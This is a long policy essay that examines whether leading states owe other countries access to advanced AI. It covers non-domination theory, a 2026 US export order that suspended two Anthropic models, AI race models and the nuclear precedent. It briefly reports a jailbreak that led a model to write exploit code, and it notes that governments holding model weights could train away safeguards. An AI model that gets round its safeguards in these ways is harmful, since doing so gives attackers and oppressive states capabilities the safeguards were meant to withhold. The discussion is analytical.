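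It is debatable how much states need the most advanced models. The nurses could probably do nearly as well with last year's model. A team that defends a power grid against hackers has a stronger claim to the newest one, since the attackers may be using it. But cyber capabilities are also the ones that leading states have the strongest security reasons to withhold, which weakens the argument.

### Why an unused power might be a wrong

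The philosophical part of the argument comes from Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997). Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in your choices. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to take account of the interests and opinions of the people it affects. On this definition, a slave whose kind master lets him do as he pleases all his life is still not free, although he would be on the familiar view that freedom is the absence of interference. The master could change his mind at any moment, so the slave has to stay in his favour. A tax office interferes with people constantly, but it doesn't dominate them if it acts under laws that they can contest.

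Pettit applied the idea to states in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), where he argues that other states, international bodies and private companies can all dominate a state. Suppose the health ministry's assistant runs on an American model. The government then has a reason to avoid quarrelling with Washington over a UN vote or a tax on technology companies, even if no American official has ever mentioned the assistant. Such caution leaves hardly any trace, so the absence of recorded threats from a supplier is weak evidence that its customers are free.

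Pettit thinks that refusing to sell can be a form of interference, and not just a failure to help. His example is a pharmacist who refuses for no good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine. The customer's complaint would be much weaker if the medicine were trivial or there were another pharmacy across the road. Frank Lovett builds this into his definition of domination in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), where a person depends more on a relationship the harder it is to leave. A ministry that could switch to another good model within a week is hardly dominated, even if its supplier is capricious.

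A harder objection is that the same argument would oblige states to share many other technologies. Most countries rely on foreigners for medicines, aircraft parts and satellite navigation. The United States controls the Global Positioning System and deliberately degraded its civilian signal until 2000. European states responded by building their own system, Galileo, without claiming that the United States owed them the technology. If AI is different, it must be because countries will depend on it for far more of what they do, which is still a prediction.

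Dependence can also be mutual. The leading states need chip-making machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and the United States needs chips from Taiwan, so the Dutch and Taiwanese governments have something to withhold in return. Pettit regards this kind of reciprocal power as one protection against domination, but the country with the rural nurses has nothing comparable to withhold.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

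The ability to cut off foreign users was hypothetical until June 2026. On 9 June the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations, so that they could find software flaws before attackers did. Anthropic had already given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields including healthcare, power and water, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*.

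On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, requiring it to have a licence to supply either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The requirement applied "to all destinations worldwide", according to ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026), so even close allies were not exempt. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

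Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no details of the danger. The company gathered that the danger concerned a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

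The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's view that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the work as routine defence and says that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, found the same flaws when Anthropic tested them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order withheld little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

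On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* puts the number of organisations at around 100, and Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised the US government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), although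 an executive order of 2 June had made such cooperation voluntary.

This is strong evidence that a government can cut off foreign users at will. The Commerce Department had long advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or code, was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions that say so, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. It also cites a pending bill that would grant the power Lutnick had apparently assumed he already had. Other agencies did not review the decision first. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told Congress that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

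Americans had ways to object. In a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026), four members of Congress asked what criteria the department had used and whether it had tested other models against them. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. A hospital in another country had no representative in Congress, and its government could do little but lobby.

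The episode is much weaker evidence that states need the most advanced models. The two models were three days old, so hardly anyone could have come to rely on them, and users could go back to older ones. The nurses might not have noticed the change. The order also hurt the United States, since the National Security Agency was among those affected. A future order might not do that harm. Companies already block access from whole countries, so a ban based on country instead of nationality would leave most American users unaffected.

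### The talks on "trusted partners"

Three days after the order, the G7 leaders met at Evian in France. Several delegations talked with American officials, chiefly Lutnick, about a scheme to give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models for cyberdefence. President Emmanuel Macron of France expected progress within weeks. He argued that wider access was in America's interest, because nobody would buy American AI that could be cut off at any moment, according to a Reuters report in Japan Today.

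If Macron is right, market pressure will restrain the supplier and no obligation is needed. The quick reversal is consistent with that, although Anthropic's new filter and its promises to the government may explain it just as well. His argument also works better for France than for a small customer whose business Washington would hardly miss, and it requires that buyers have another supplier. China offered an alternative the same week. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join WAICO, which Beijing was then setting up. Two competing suppliers are safer than one, but a country whose hospitals are built around one supplier's model will find it expensive to switch.

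Macron's point could even support a treaty. A supplier that had bound itself not to cut off customers without cause would have a more attractive product, just as deposit insurance makes a bank more attractive.

The G7 scheme seems to have produced no results, perhaps because it was no longer urgent once the controls were lifted. The United States runs a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies early access to the most advanced models, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that people outside the administration are uncertain about it. In any case, the programme doesn't protect partners from Washington, which draws up the list of partners and can revise it.

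Britain discovered this in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier AI, until American agencies had examined them. An American official said the policy applied to every new frontier model and that the developers were "American companies" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). The institute did not get Mythos 5.1, though it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. British officials played down the matter and stressed the two countries' close cooperation (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). Pettit would expect a dependent government to talk like this, although the officials may have believed what they said.

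By 12 October Washington had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A day later the administration still had not published its framework for new models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists as an open question whether the framework rules out sharing these models with foreign governments.

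### What sharing would have to include

Supplier states could still cut off hosted access if they provided more of it, however cheaply. Their power would even grow if the ministry closed its own language project, because it would then be harder for the ministry to leave. The argument from dependence therefore supports providing weights, know-how and compute on the recipient's territory, whereas the argument from justice mostly supported cheap services and money.

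None of these makes a country permanently independent, because it will have to ask again when it wants newer models or more chips. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended its licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers more likely routes for diversion, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). The department also tightened the rules on data centres abroad that supply large amounts of compute to companies based in China and certain other countries. A Brazilian university can keep the chips it has but may need a US licence to buy more.

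The argument is also in tension with making the obligation conditional. Delivering weights in instalments gives the leading state leverage over the recipient whether or not the recipient keeps its word. On Pettit's view, the solution is to take the decision to stop deliveries away from the leading state. An independent panel could judge whether the recipient had broken its commitments, so that the leading state could not stop deliveries merely because the two governments had fallen out.

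A treaty could apply the same idea to hosted access. It might require published criteria, three months' notice and a right of appeal before any cut-off. This would make the power to cut off access less arbitrary without moving any chips. But the servers would still be in the leading state, and if that state ignored the panel, the nurses would lose their assistant before they won their case.

Escrow would be a stronger safeguard. A neutral institution would hold a copy of the weights and release it if the provider cut off a recipient without good cause. Businesses use similar arrangements to protect themselves in case a software supplier goes bankrupt. The recipient would need chips ready to run the model, and the leading state would have to trust the institution to protect the weights from theft. But the developer would keep its exclusivity as long as its government did not cut off access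 unjustifiably.

### When the gift is a means of pressure

Besides the risk that a state sharing its technology reneges, Dennis and colleagues warn that it may use sharing to coerce the recipient. Such a state would still be interested in the recipient, but would demand something in return for continuing to share, such as a military base or a ban on a rival's equipment.

The United States used other technology in roughly this way in March 2025, when it suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine and Ukrainian users' access to commercial satellite images through a US government programme. It restored both within days, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a ceasefire. Losing access mattered because Ukraine had benefited from the programme. AI services would suit this kind of pressure, since a provider can switch them off for one country in minutes and back on when that country gives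 way.

A binding duty to share helps against coercion only if it forbids the supplying state to add conditions later. If a treaty allowed suspension for "serious concerns", that state could legally threaten to stop sharing.

### A freer government and a less free people

An obligation to share AI with states would put it in the hands of governments, some of which oppress their citizens. A government with its own copy of a capable model could use it to read private messages in bulk, pick out critics and write propaganda in every local language. It could also retrain the model not to refuse such work. If the model is hosted abroad, the provider can close the account of a police force that misuses it. This power to cut off access threatens the government's independence, but it may also be the only check on what the government does at home.

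Research on facial recognition, an older kind of AI, provides some evidence for this worry. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protest. General-purpose models are a different technology, and most recipient states have no police force comparable to China's. Still, a model that can read a million messages a day partly makes up for a shortage of police.

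Pettit values the independence of states because of what it does for their people, so in his theory only governments that represent their citizens have a full claim to non-domination. A duty to share based on that claim would exclude dictatorships. Someone would then have to judge which governments qualify, and if the leading states did so, they would regain much of the power that sharing was supposed to remove. Giving technology to hospitals and universities instead of ministries avoids some of the problem, though a determined government can take over a university's data centre.

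The danger also depends on what the government could get anyway. If the secret police already have an open-weight model that is good enough for their purposes, a slightly better one adds little to the danger. Sharing chips would make a larger difference, because they are scarcer than models.

### Ways out that need no obligation

Downloading an open-weight model is the cheapest protection against a cut-off. The ministry could keep using the best hosted assistant while maintaining an open one, tested in the national language, for emergencies. To replace the whole service, the open model would have to process the nurses' 1.6 billion tokens a day, or about 56,000 tokens a second if most questions came within eight working hours. If one eight-chip machine handled 5,000 tokens a second and cost $400,000, the ministry would need twelve machines. They would cost $4.8 million, or about twenty months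 of the $2.9 million annual bill for hosted access. A reserve for urgent questions only could be much smaller. If a foreign government then ordered the hosted service cut off, the nurses could still use the open model, though it would be a few months to a year behind.

Abecassis and colleagues think this protection may not last. They expect security agencies in the leading states to press for an end to open releases once models become dangerous enough, which would let the gap widen. They add that some open models have restrictive licences. The licence for Meta's Llama, for example, prohibits most military uses. These are good reasons for a defence ministry not to rely on open models alone, but weaker ones for a health ministry, which would keep the models it had already downloaded.

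Building a national champion, a domestic company that trains its own frontier model, would give a country more control. But few countries can afford it. Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the computing cluster it requires will cost $20.6 billion. A country that pays for this alone also duplicates its neighbours' work.

Their own proposal is that mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources, which they call bridge powers, develop frontier models together. They compare the partnership to CERN, the European physics laboratory, and to Airbus. Training costs the same however many people later use the model, so it makes sense to share the cost. Ten countries could split that $20.6 billion cluster for about $2 billion each. Members would pool computing power, researchers and specialised data, govern the project jointly, and have guaranteed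 access to what it produced.

The other six members of the G7 start far behind the United States and China in computing power. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and China had 231,000. The other six had 79,000 between them, about 7% of the American total. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027, which would be a large increase if they open on time. But American companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Abecassis and colleagues count on better methods to make up part of the difference, and cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which got close to the frontier for less money, although staying close is harder than getting there.

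Talent is the more promising part of the blueprint's case. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who left their home countries long ago for better-paid jobs in the United States, and the blueprint depends on many of them wanting to return.

A partnership would also leave its members partly dependent on others. It would run on chips that American companies design and the American government regulates, and the authors accept that it can't remove every dependency at once. But it would strengthen its members' bargaining position, because a country with a good model of its own has less to fear from a cut-off and more to offer in a negotiation. Joint development serves this purpose better than an obligation to share, which leaves recipients waiting for a leading state to comply.

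The proposal does much less for countries that have neither the money nor the researchers to join. If the partnership sold access on fair terms, the health ministry would have a third supplier, and each supplier would have less power over the ministry.

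## The argument that sharing can prevent a dangerous race

A third argument is that sharing could make the leading state itself safer, whereas the arguments from justice and from dependence concern what recipients would gain. If two states are racing to build powerful AI, each has a reason to deploy systems before it understands them, and an accident could hurt both. The leader might therefore do better to give its rival some technology in return for a promise to stay out of the race.

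Stafford and Trager (2022) model this idea mathematically in *The IAEA Solution*. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency because they see the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers civilian technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons, as an example of such a bargain.

### A race between two states

The game has two players, a leader and a rival that starts some way behind. Each has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in units, and the difference between the two stocks is the gap. Every period follows the same order:

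1. Each player decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. Research yields one new unit with a fixed probability. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident or a tool that terrorists adapt, and a failure hurts both players no matter who caused it.
3. Any discovery may turn out to be the decisive one, which Stafford and Trager call transformative AI. Nobody knows beforehand which discovery it will be. Once a player makes it, the race is over.
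4. If the race continues, the player who is ahead decides how many units, if any, to give to the other.

Each unit of knowledge yields a total of α per period. If both players have the unit, each gets α/2, and if only the leader has it, the leader gets all of α. After the decisive discovery, the winner also receives a prize τ in every period, and the loser suffers a loss of κ.

Suppose α is 0.9, the leader has 10 units and the rival has 8. The leader earns 0.45 on each of the eight units they have in common and 0.9 on each of its two extra units, for a total of 5.4. The rival earns 3.6. The leader then makes a discovery and must decide whether to share one of its older units with the rival.

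| | Leader's units | Rival's units | Leader earns per period | Rival earns per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 10 | 8 | 5.40 | 3.60 |
| Leader shares nothing | 11 | 8 | 6.30 | 3.60 |
| Leader shares one older unit | 11 | 9 | 5.85 | 4.05 |

Sharing moves 0.45 a period from the leader to the rival, leaving total income at 9.9. Both players still earn more than they did before the discovery, and the gap between them returns to two.

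### The bargain and its penalty

In the cooperative outcome, the rival does no research. The leader hands over one older unit whenever it makes a discovery, so the gap stays constant, but it keeps the decisive discovery for itself. If the leader fails to share after any other discovery, or the rival does any research, cooperation ends for good and each player does what it would have done without a deal, which usually means racing. Game theorists call this penalty a grim trigger. No court has to impose it, because a player who expects no further cooperation has no reason to hold back.

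A preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager, dated July 2022, gives an example with high stakes. A period of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being decisive. One player's research is expected to cause failures that reduce each player's payoff by 0.25 a period. The winner gains 1 a period and the loser loses 4. Both players value a payoff in the next period at 95% of the same payoff now. With these numbers and α at 0.9, both cooperate when the gap is two. When it is one, the rival breaks the deal, and when it is three or more, the leader does. The paper's public summary doesn't include the example, but it states the same general result that when the rewards of winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small.

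By a rough calculation, the rival would do research without a deal, however far behind it was. A new unit would earn it 0.45 a period from the next period on, which is worth 8.55 today. A 40% chance of that is worth about 3.4, and the research costs 1.25 including the expected failures. The deal would give the rival new units at nearly the same pace without the research cost, but it would have to give up its chance of winning, which is too valuable to give up at a gap of one.

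Keeping a discovery to itself is worth 0.45 a period to the leader, while winning rather than losing is worth 5 a period. If the decisive discovery were imminent, a 9% risk of losing would therefore cancel the gain from not sharing. The risk would have to be higher if the decisive discovery were further away, and could be somewhat lower once the leader counts the failures that a racing rival would cause. At a gap of three, the rival is too unlikely to catch up, so the leader would rather keep what it finds.

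Stafford and Trager then reduce the harm of losing from 4 to 1, with everything else unchanged. The rival would now accept a deal at any gap, but the leader never offers one because losing would no longer harm it enough to make a deal worthwhile. So in this model, higher stakes can make cooperation easier. The result also depends on ordinary AI knowledge, since a rival that is far enough behind gives up even without a deal if that knowledge has little value, and no deal is possible at any gap if it is very valuable.

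The argument implies an odd choice of recipients. The middle-income country with the rural nurses has no prospect of building frontier AI, so a leading state gains nothing by sharing technology in exchange for that country's restraint. Only the other leading state could credibly threaten to race. By this reasoning, the United States today should share technology with China before it shares any with Tanzania.

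### Why technology can work where cash fails

The leader could pay its rival to stay out of the race. A single large payment would not work, because the rival could take the money and resume research the next day. Regular payments are also a problem, because the leader keeps learning while the rival does not, so each discovery widens the gap between them.

If the rival would give up racing even without payment once the gap reached ten, the leader would stop paying at that point. At a gap of nine, the rival knows that the next discovery will end its income, so it does better to start racing while it still has some chance. The leader expects this and sees no point in paying at nine. The same reasoning applies at eight, at seven, and so on down to the current gap, so the deal collapses before anyone has paid anything. Sharing technology avoids this because it keeps the gap constant, so the rival's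 threat to return to the race does not weaken over time.

Cash deals don't always fail. In the draft, they break down when discoveries come quickly but the decisive one is probably a long way off. If discoveries are slow, the rival is content to wait, because even near the end it can expect many more payments. In some cases, only cash works. The draft therefore doesn't show that technology is always better than money, though many people in 2022 did see AI as making fast progress towards a distant goal.

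Stafford and Trager mention in a footnote that the leader could also let the rival use the technology through an API without revealing how it works. They don't analyse this option, but API access would presumably have much the same effect as cash, since the rival would benefit from it and still fall behind. So the argument supports sharing know-how and older model weights. Chips are a harder case, because they would help the rival do research faster if it broke the deal.

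The draft suggests two ways to define "one unit" so that officials could deliver it. The leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. Either way, the rival would get older methods while the leader worked on new ones.

### What the model takes for granted

Stafford and Trager assume that a player runs no risk of failure with knowledge it has been given, because the leader has already used the technology successfully and can pass on what it learned about operating and regulating it. This is plausible for some accidents but much less so for misuse, because a government with a model's weights can train away its safeguards and use it for things the leader never tried. The leader also doesn't always know that its own systems are safe, as the dispute over Fable 5's safeguards showed. If shared knowledge caused as many failures as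 new research, the leader's only remaining reason to share would be the fear of being overtaken.

The assumption that the leader keeps the decisive discovery is at least as doubtful. In the draft's example, the leader needs ten discoveries on average. Suppose it needs exactly ten, and starts with a stock of 10 to the rival's 8. The leader shares nine units along the way, so it finishes with 20 and the rival with 17. Including the prize, the leader's income more than doubles, from 5.4 to 11.35 a period. The rival's income rises from 3.6 to 7.65, then falls to 3.65, about where it began, when it starts to pay the loser's cost.

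The rival might still prefer this to a race that it would probably lose at greater expense. But a real government would surely also ask for a share of the decisive technology, and the leader could not credibly promise one, because the rival would have no way to threaten the leader once the race was over. The same problem undermines cash payments. So the model does not support a duty to share the most powerful systems, which are often the ones that advocates of sharing care about most.

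The players also cannot tell when the race is about to end, because each discovery has the same one in ten chance of being decisive, whether it is the second or the thirtieth. If both states came to believe that the next discovery would very likely end the race, the rival would expect few further deliveries and could lose everything by waiting. The deal works best early, when the decisive discovery still seems far off.

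This argument also requires that the rival can't get the technology elsewhere. Stafford and Trager point out that limiting the spread of a technology preserves its value as a reward for restraint. Export controls are therefore part of the bargain, whereas in the other two arguments they are mainly an obstacle. An offer of last year's version is worth very little if Chinese companies can match an American method within a few months, or if anyone can download an equivalent model.

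Imperfect monitoring does not always rule out a sharing deal. In one variant of the model, the rival can do research in secret and hide its discoveries while receiving the leader's technology. A deal can still hold if the decisive discovery is far off, or if failures are likely or damaging, because the rival then expects to lose more from secret research than it gains from the chance of winning. In another variant, the rival can't see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader promises to share one unit of technology at fixed intervals. This can also work, but if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing to share, the rival can't tell this from cheating, and the deal ends. These results don't show whether inspectors could find a hidden training run in practice.

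The model leaves out the effects on everyone outside the deal. Only one of the two states does research, so discoveries come more slowly overall. The draft acknowledges that this could be a net loss for the world if the technology is very useful to others. But if the technology is dangerous enough, a complete ban on some research might be better than a sharing deal.

### Why an unconditional duty would undo the bargain

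The bargain works because the leader stops sharing if the rival starts to race. An unconditional duty to share would remove that penalty. Stafford and Trager don't discuss such a duty, so this is an inference from their model.

If a treaty obliges the leader to hand over one unit after every discovery, whatever the rival does, the rival loses no deliveries by doing research. With the draft's numbers, a period of research still brings the rival about 3.4 for a cost of 1.25, plus a chance of winning, so it accepts the technology and races as well. The leader's gifts cancel its own progress, and each discovery by the rival narrows the gap. At 0.4 discoveries a period, a gap of two would last about five periods, while the leader needs 25 periods on average to reach the decisive discovery, so the two would probably be level long before the end. In an ordinary race between equally productive players,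 the gap does not tend to close in this way, so the treaty would make the race closer instead of preventing it.

A duty to share all research older than, say, two years would do less damage, because the rival would benefit from its own work only if that work went beyond what it would soon receive anyway. But the duty would still give the rival no reason to stay out of the race.

This objection applies only to sharing with states that could race. It does not apply to a duty to share unconditionally with the country that has the rural nurses, unless that country passes the technology on, though such a duty is open to other objections. A treaty could therefore require states to provide hosted services or old models to poor states without conditions, and set strict conditions on anything shared with a serious competitor.

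It is less clear what a binding duty would add to the bargain. At a gap of two, both players keep the deal voluntarily. At a gap of three, the leader wants to stop sharing, and signing a treaty won't change that unless somebody else can punish the leader for stopping. A treaty could still help by settling in advance what counts as a unit, when deliveries are due and what research the rival must avoid. Stafford and Trager suggest that an international agency could arrange such deals, which would make them easier to reach. The agency might also decide whether either side had broken the terms, which would partly provide the independent panel that non-domination seems to require. The panel would have to be able to stop deliveries quickly, because a rival that could keep racing during two years of hearings would have little reason to fear the penalty.

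### When catching up makes a race more dangerous

Two other models show what may happen when a rival gets closer without promising anything in return. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two players each gradually learn how to use a dangerous technology and, without bargaining, decide in every period whether to deploy it or wait. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster for both sides. A disaster lowers each player's payoff by 1. Losing the contest lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is always less than 1 and stands for enmity, or how much a player minds the other's victory.

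In this model, catching up can raise or lower the total risk. Suppose, in a simplified version with a single chance to act, that a state which is behind will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys what it has, there is an 11% chance of disaster and a 30% chance of victory, and otherwise it still loses.

- If losing costs 0.6, waiting costs 0.6 and gambling costs about 0.46 on average, so the state gambles.
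- If losing costs only 0.1, waiting costs 0.1 and gambling about 0.17, so it waits.
- If losing costs 0.6 but the chance of victory is just 2%, gambling costs about 0.63, and again it waits.

The dangerous state is one that hates to lose and has a decent weapon. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a safer version, so it has less need to gamble and the total risk falls. But if a state had been holding off on deployment, catching up may raise the risk by giving it something worth deploying.

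Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example with fairly low enmity, both players always deploy their most powerful version when its risk of disaster is below about 17%, and neither ever does when the risk is above about 20%. Safety research that cut the risk from 22% to 15% would thus tempt both to deploy a version they had been holding back. Even sharing safety know-how, which most people would consider harmless, could do harm if it made the technology only a little safer. When enmity is high, the states may already be deploying their riskiest versions, and in that case the same know-how helps.

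None of this amounts to a rule about whether to help a rival catch up. Stafford and colleagues warn against generalizing too far from their results, and suggest that reducing the enmity itself may be more effective.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simpler and more pessimistic model. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI works without disaster. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 minus e to the others, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

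When the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety equals its lead divided by enmity. For example, a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8 give a safety level of 0.5. To finish first, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.1, so winning would be worth slightly less than 0.1 to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI succeeds half the time, and that success is worth 0.2 to the second team, for an expected value of 0.1. The second team therefore has no reason to cut its safety far enough to win. If the leader were any safer, the second team would overtake it.

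If the leader shares enough technology to halve its lead to 0.2 while enmity stays at 0.8, its safety falls to 0.25 and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. But Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies among the ways to reduce enmity. If sharing also cut enmity to 0.4, safety would return to 0.5. To leave the risk unchanged, sharing has to reduce enmity in the same proportion as it reduces the lead, which is a lot to expect from a technology transfer.

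There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Its teams choose only once, so nobody can reward restraint or punish a breach, and *The IAEA Solution* depends on both to make sharing work. The draft of that paper also objects that the model assumes each team knows exactly what it must do to win, and that a tiny advantage brings total victory. Nobody knows what the decisive discovery in AI would require. The second assumption is a real weakness, because *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. If second place were nearly as good as first, a leader would have less to fear from a closer rival.

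### The case for protecting the lead

The opposite policy is to keep the rival as far behind as possible and use the time to be careful. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He thinks a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, but that any decision to slow down, especially in the near term, should be one that "protects the lead of the US and its allies" (quoted in The Irish Times, *West fears AI may kill us all*). According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he wants the lead to be "as large as possible". He would withhold advanced chips from China, act against chip smuggling and stop companies in authoritarian countries from training their models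 on American models' outputs without permission.

The reasoning fits Armstrong and colleagues' formula well. A company can spend six months on testing and still be first if it is a year ahead, but not if it is only a month ahead. Anthropic had argued earlier in 2026 that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that this would help them engage with Chinese experts on safety. Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but doesn't refute it.

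But a lead makes people safer only if whoever has it uses it to work on safety, and President Trump has refused to slow down. Kumari (2026) quotes him in *AI slow down* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that takes this view will use a larger lead to get further ahead.

Protecting a lead may also increase enmity. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times calling Amodei's plan an attempt to uphold "Washington's monopolistic hegemony". If restrictions doubled both the American lead and Chinese enmity, the safety level in Armstrong and colleagues' model would not change. The restrictions may not widen the lead at all. NDTV reports that China has continuously narrowed the gap despite them and could retaliate by limiting rare earth exports. *Safety Not Guaranteed* identifies a capable rival that is slightly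 behind and would mind losing very much as the most likely to gamble.

How far China is behind the United States depends on what one counts. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, not a few months' lead in research. Abecassis and colleagues' count for October 2025 gives a ratio of under five to one. This could make a sharing deal hard to reach, because China's models may be too close to America's for China to accept one, while China may have so few chips by comparison that the United States sees no need to offer one. But if most of the American advantage is in compute, handing over older methods would reduce its lead by less than the word "sharing" suggests.

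Amodei's condition is compatible with the bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, because the leader in that model stays ahead throughout and makes the decisive discovery itself. It is incompatible with an unconditional duty to share, or with sending China large numbers of chips. His plan ends with global coordination, and China would presumably want something in return for taking part. The measures in NDTV's account only take things away. Sharing older models and training methods would give China something, but China would have to accept second place in return, and in the draft's example the rival refuses to do that when it is only one step behind.

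## What the nuclear bargain required and what it led to

The bargain in *The IAEA Solution* has a precedent in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, which promised help with civilian technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. People who want states to trade AI technology for restraint usually have this treaty in mind. The treaty supports a duty to share AI only if the promise of help bound the suppliers and the help did not itself spread nuclear weapons, and scholars dispute both points.

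### From the Baruch Plan to Atoms for Peace

The United States first proposed to share nuclear technology by taking it out of all national control, including its own. In the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, advisers to the State Department concluded that atomic weapons and civilian atomic energy depend on the same industry and technology (Miller 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). They therefore wanted an international authority to control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity. Countries would still get electricity and medical isotopes.

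Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, took a version of the plan to the United Nations in June. He added a rule that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a breach. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither side gave way, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

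Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the years 1944 to 1951 and found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. According to this review, Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the Baruch Plan's failure to the early Cold War, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, also covered in the review, conclude that Moscow rejected the plan because it seemed designed to make American dominance permanent. China could see an AI deal that kept the United States permanently ahead in much the same way.

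In December 1953 President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal, which became known as Atoms for Peace. Governments would give some of their uranium to a new international agency, which would make it available for power, medicine and farming. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but it never became the large uranium bank Eisenhower had described. Most countries got their reactors and fuel directly from a supplier state, under agreements to use them peacefully.

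The suppliers were not obliged to give anyone this help and chose who received it. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, analysed more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that suppliers acted mainly for strategic reasons, and that norms and concern about proliferation explained very little. Most of those agreements date from after 1968, so the treaty's promise of help doesn't seem to have changed the pattern much.

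### What the treaty obliges a supplier to do

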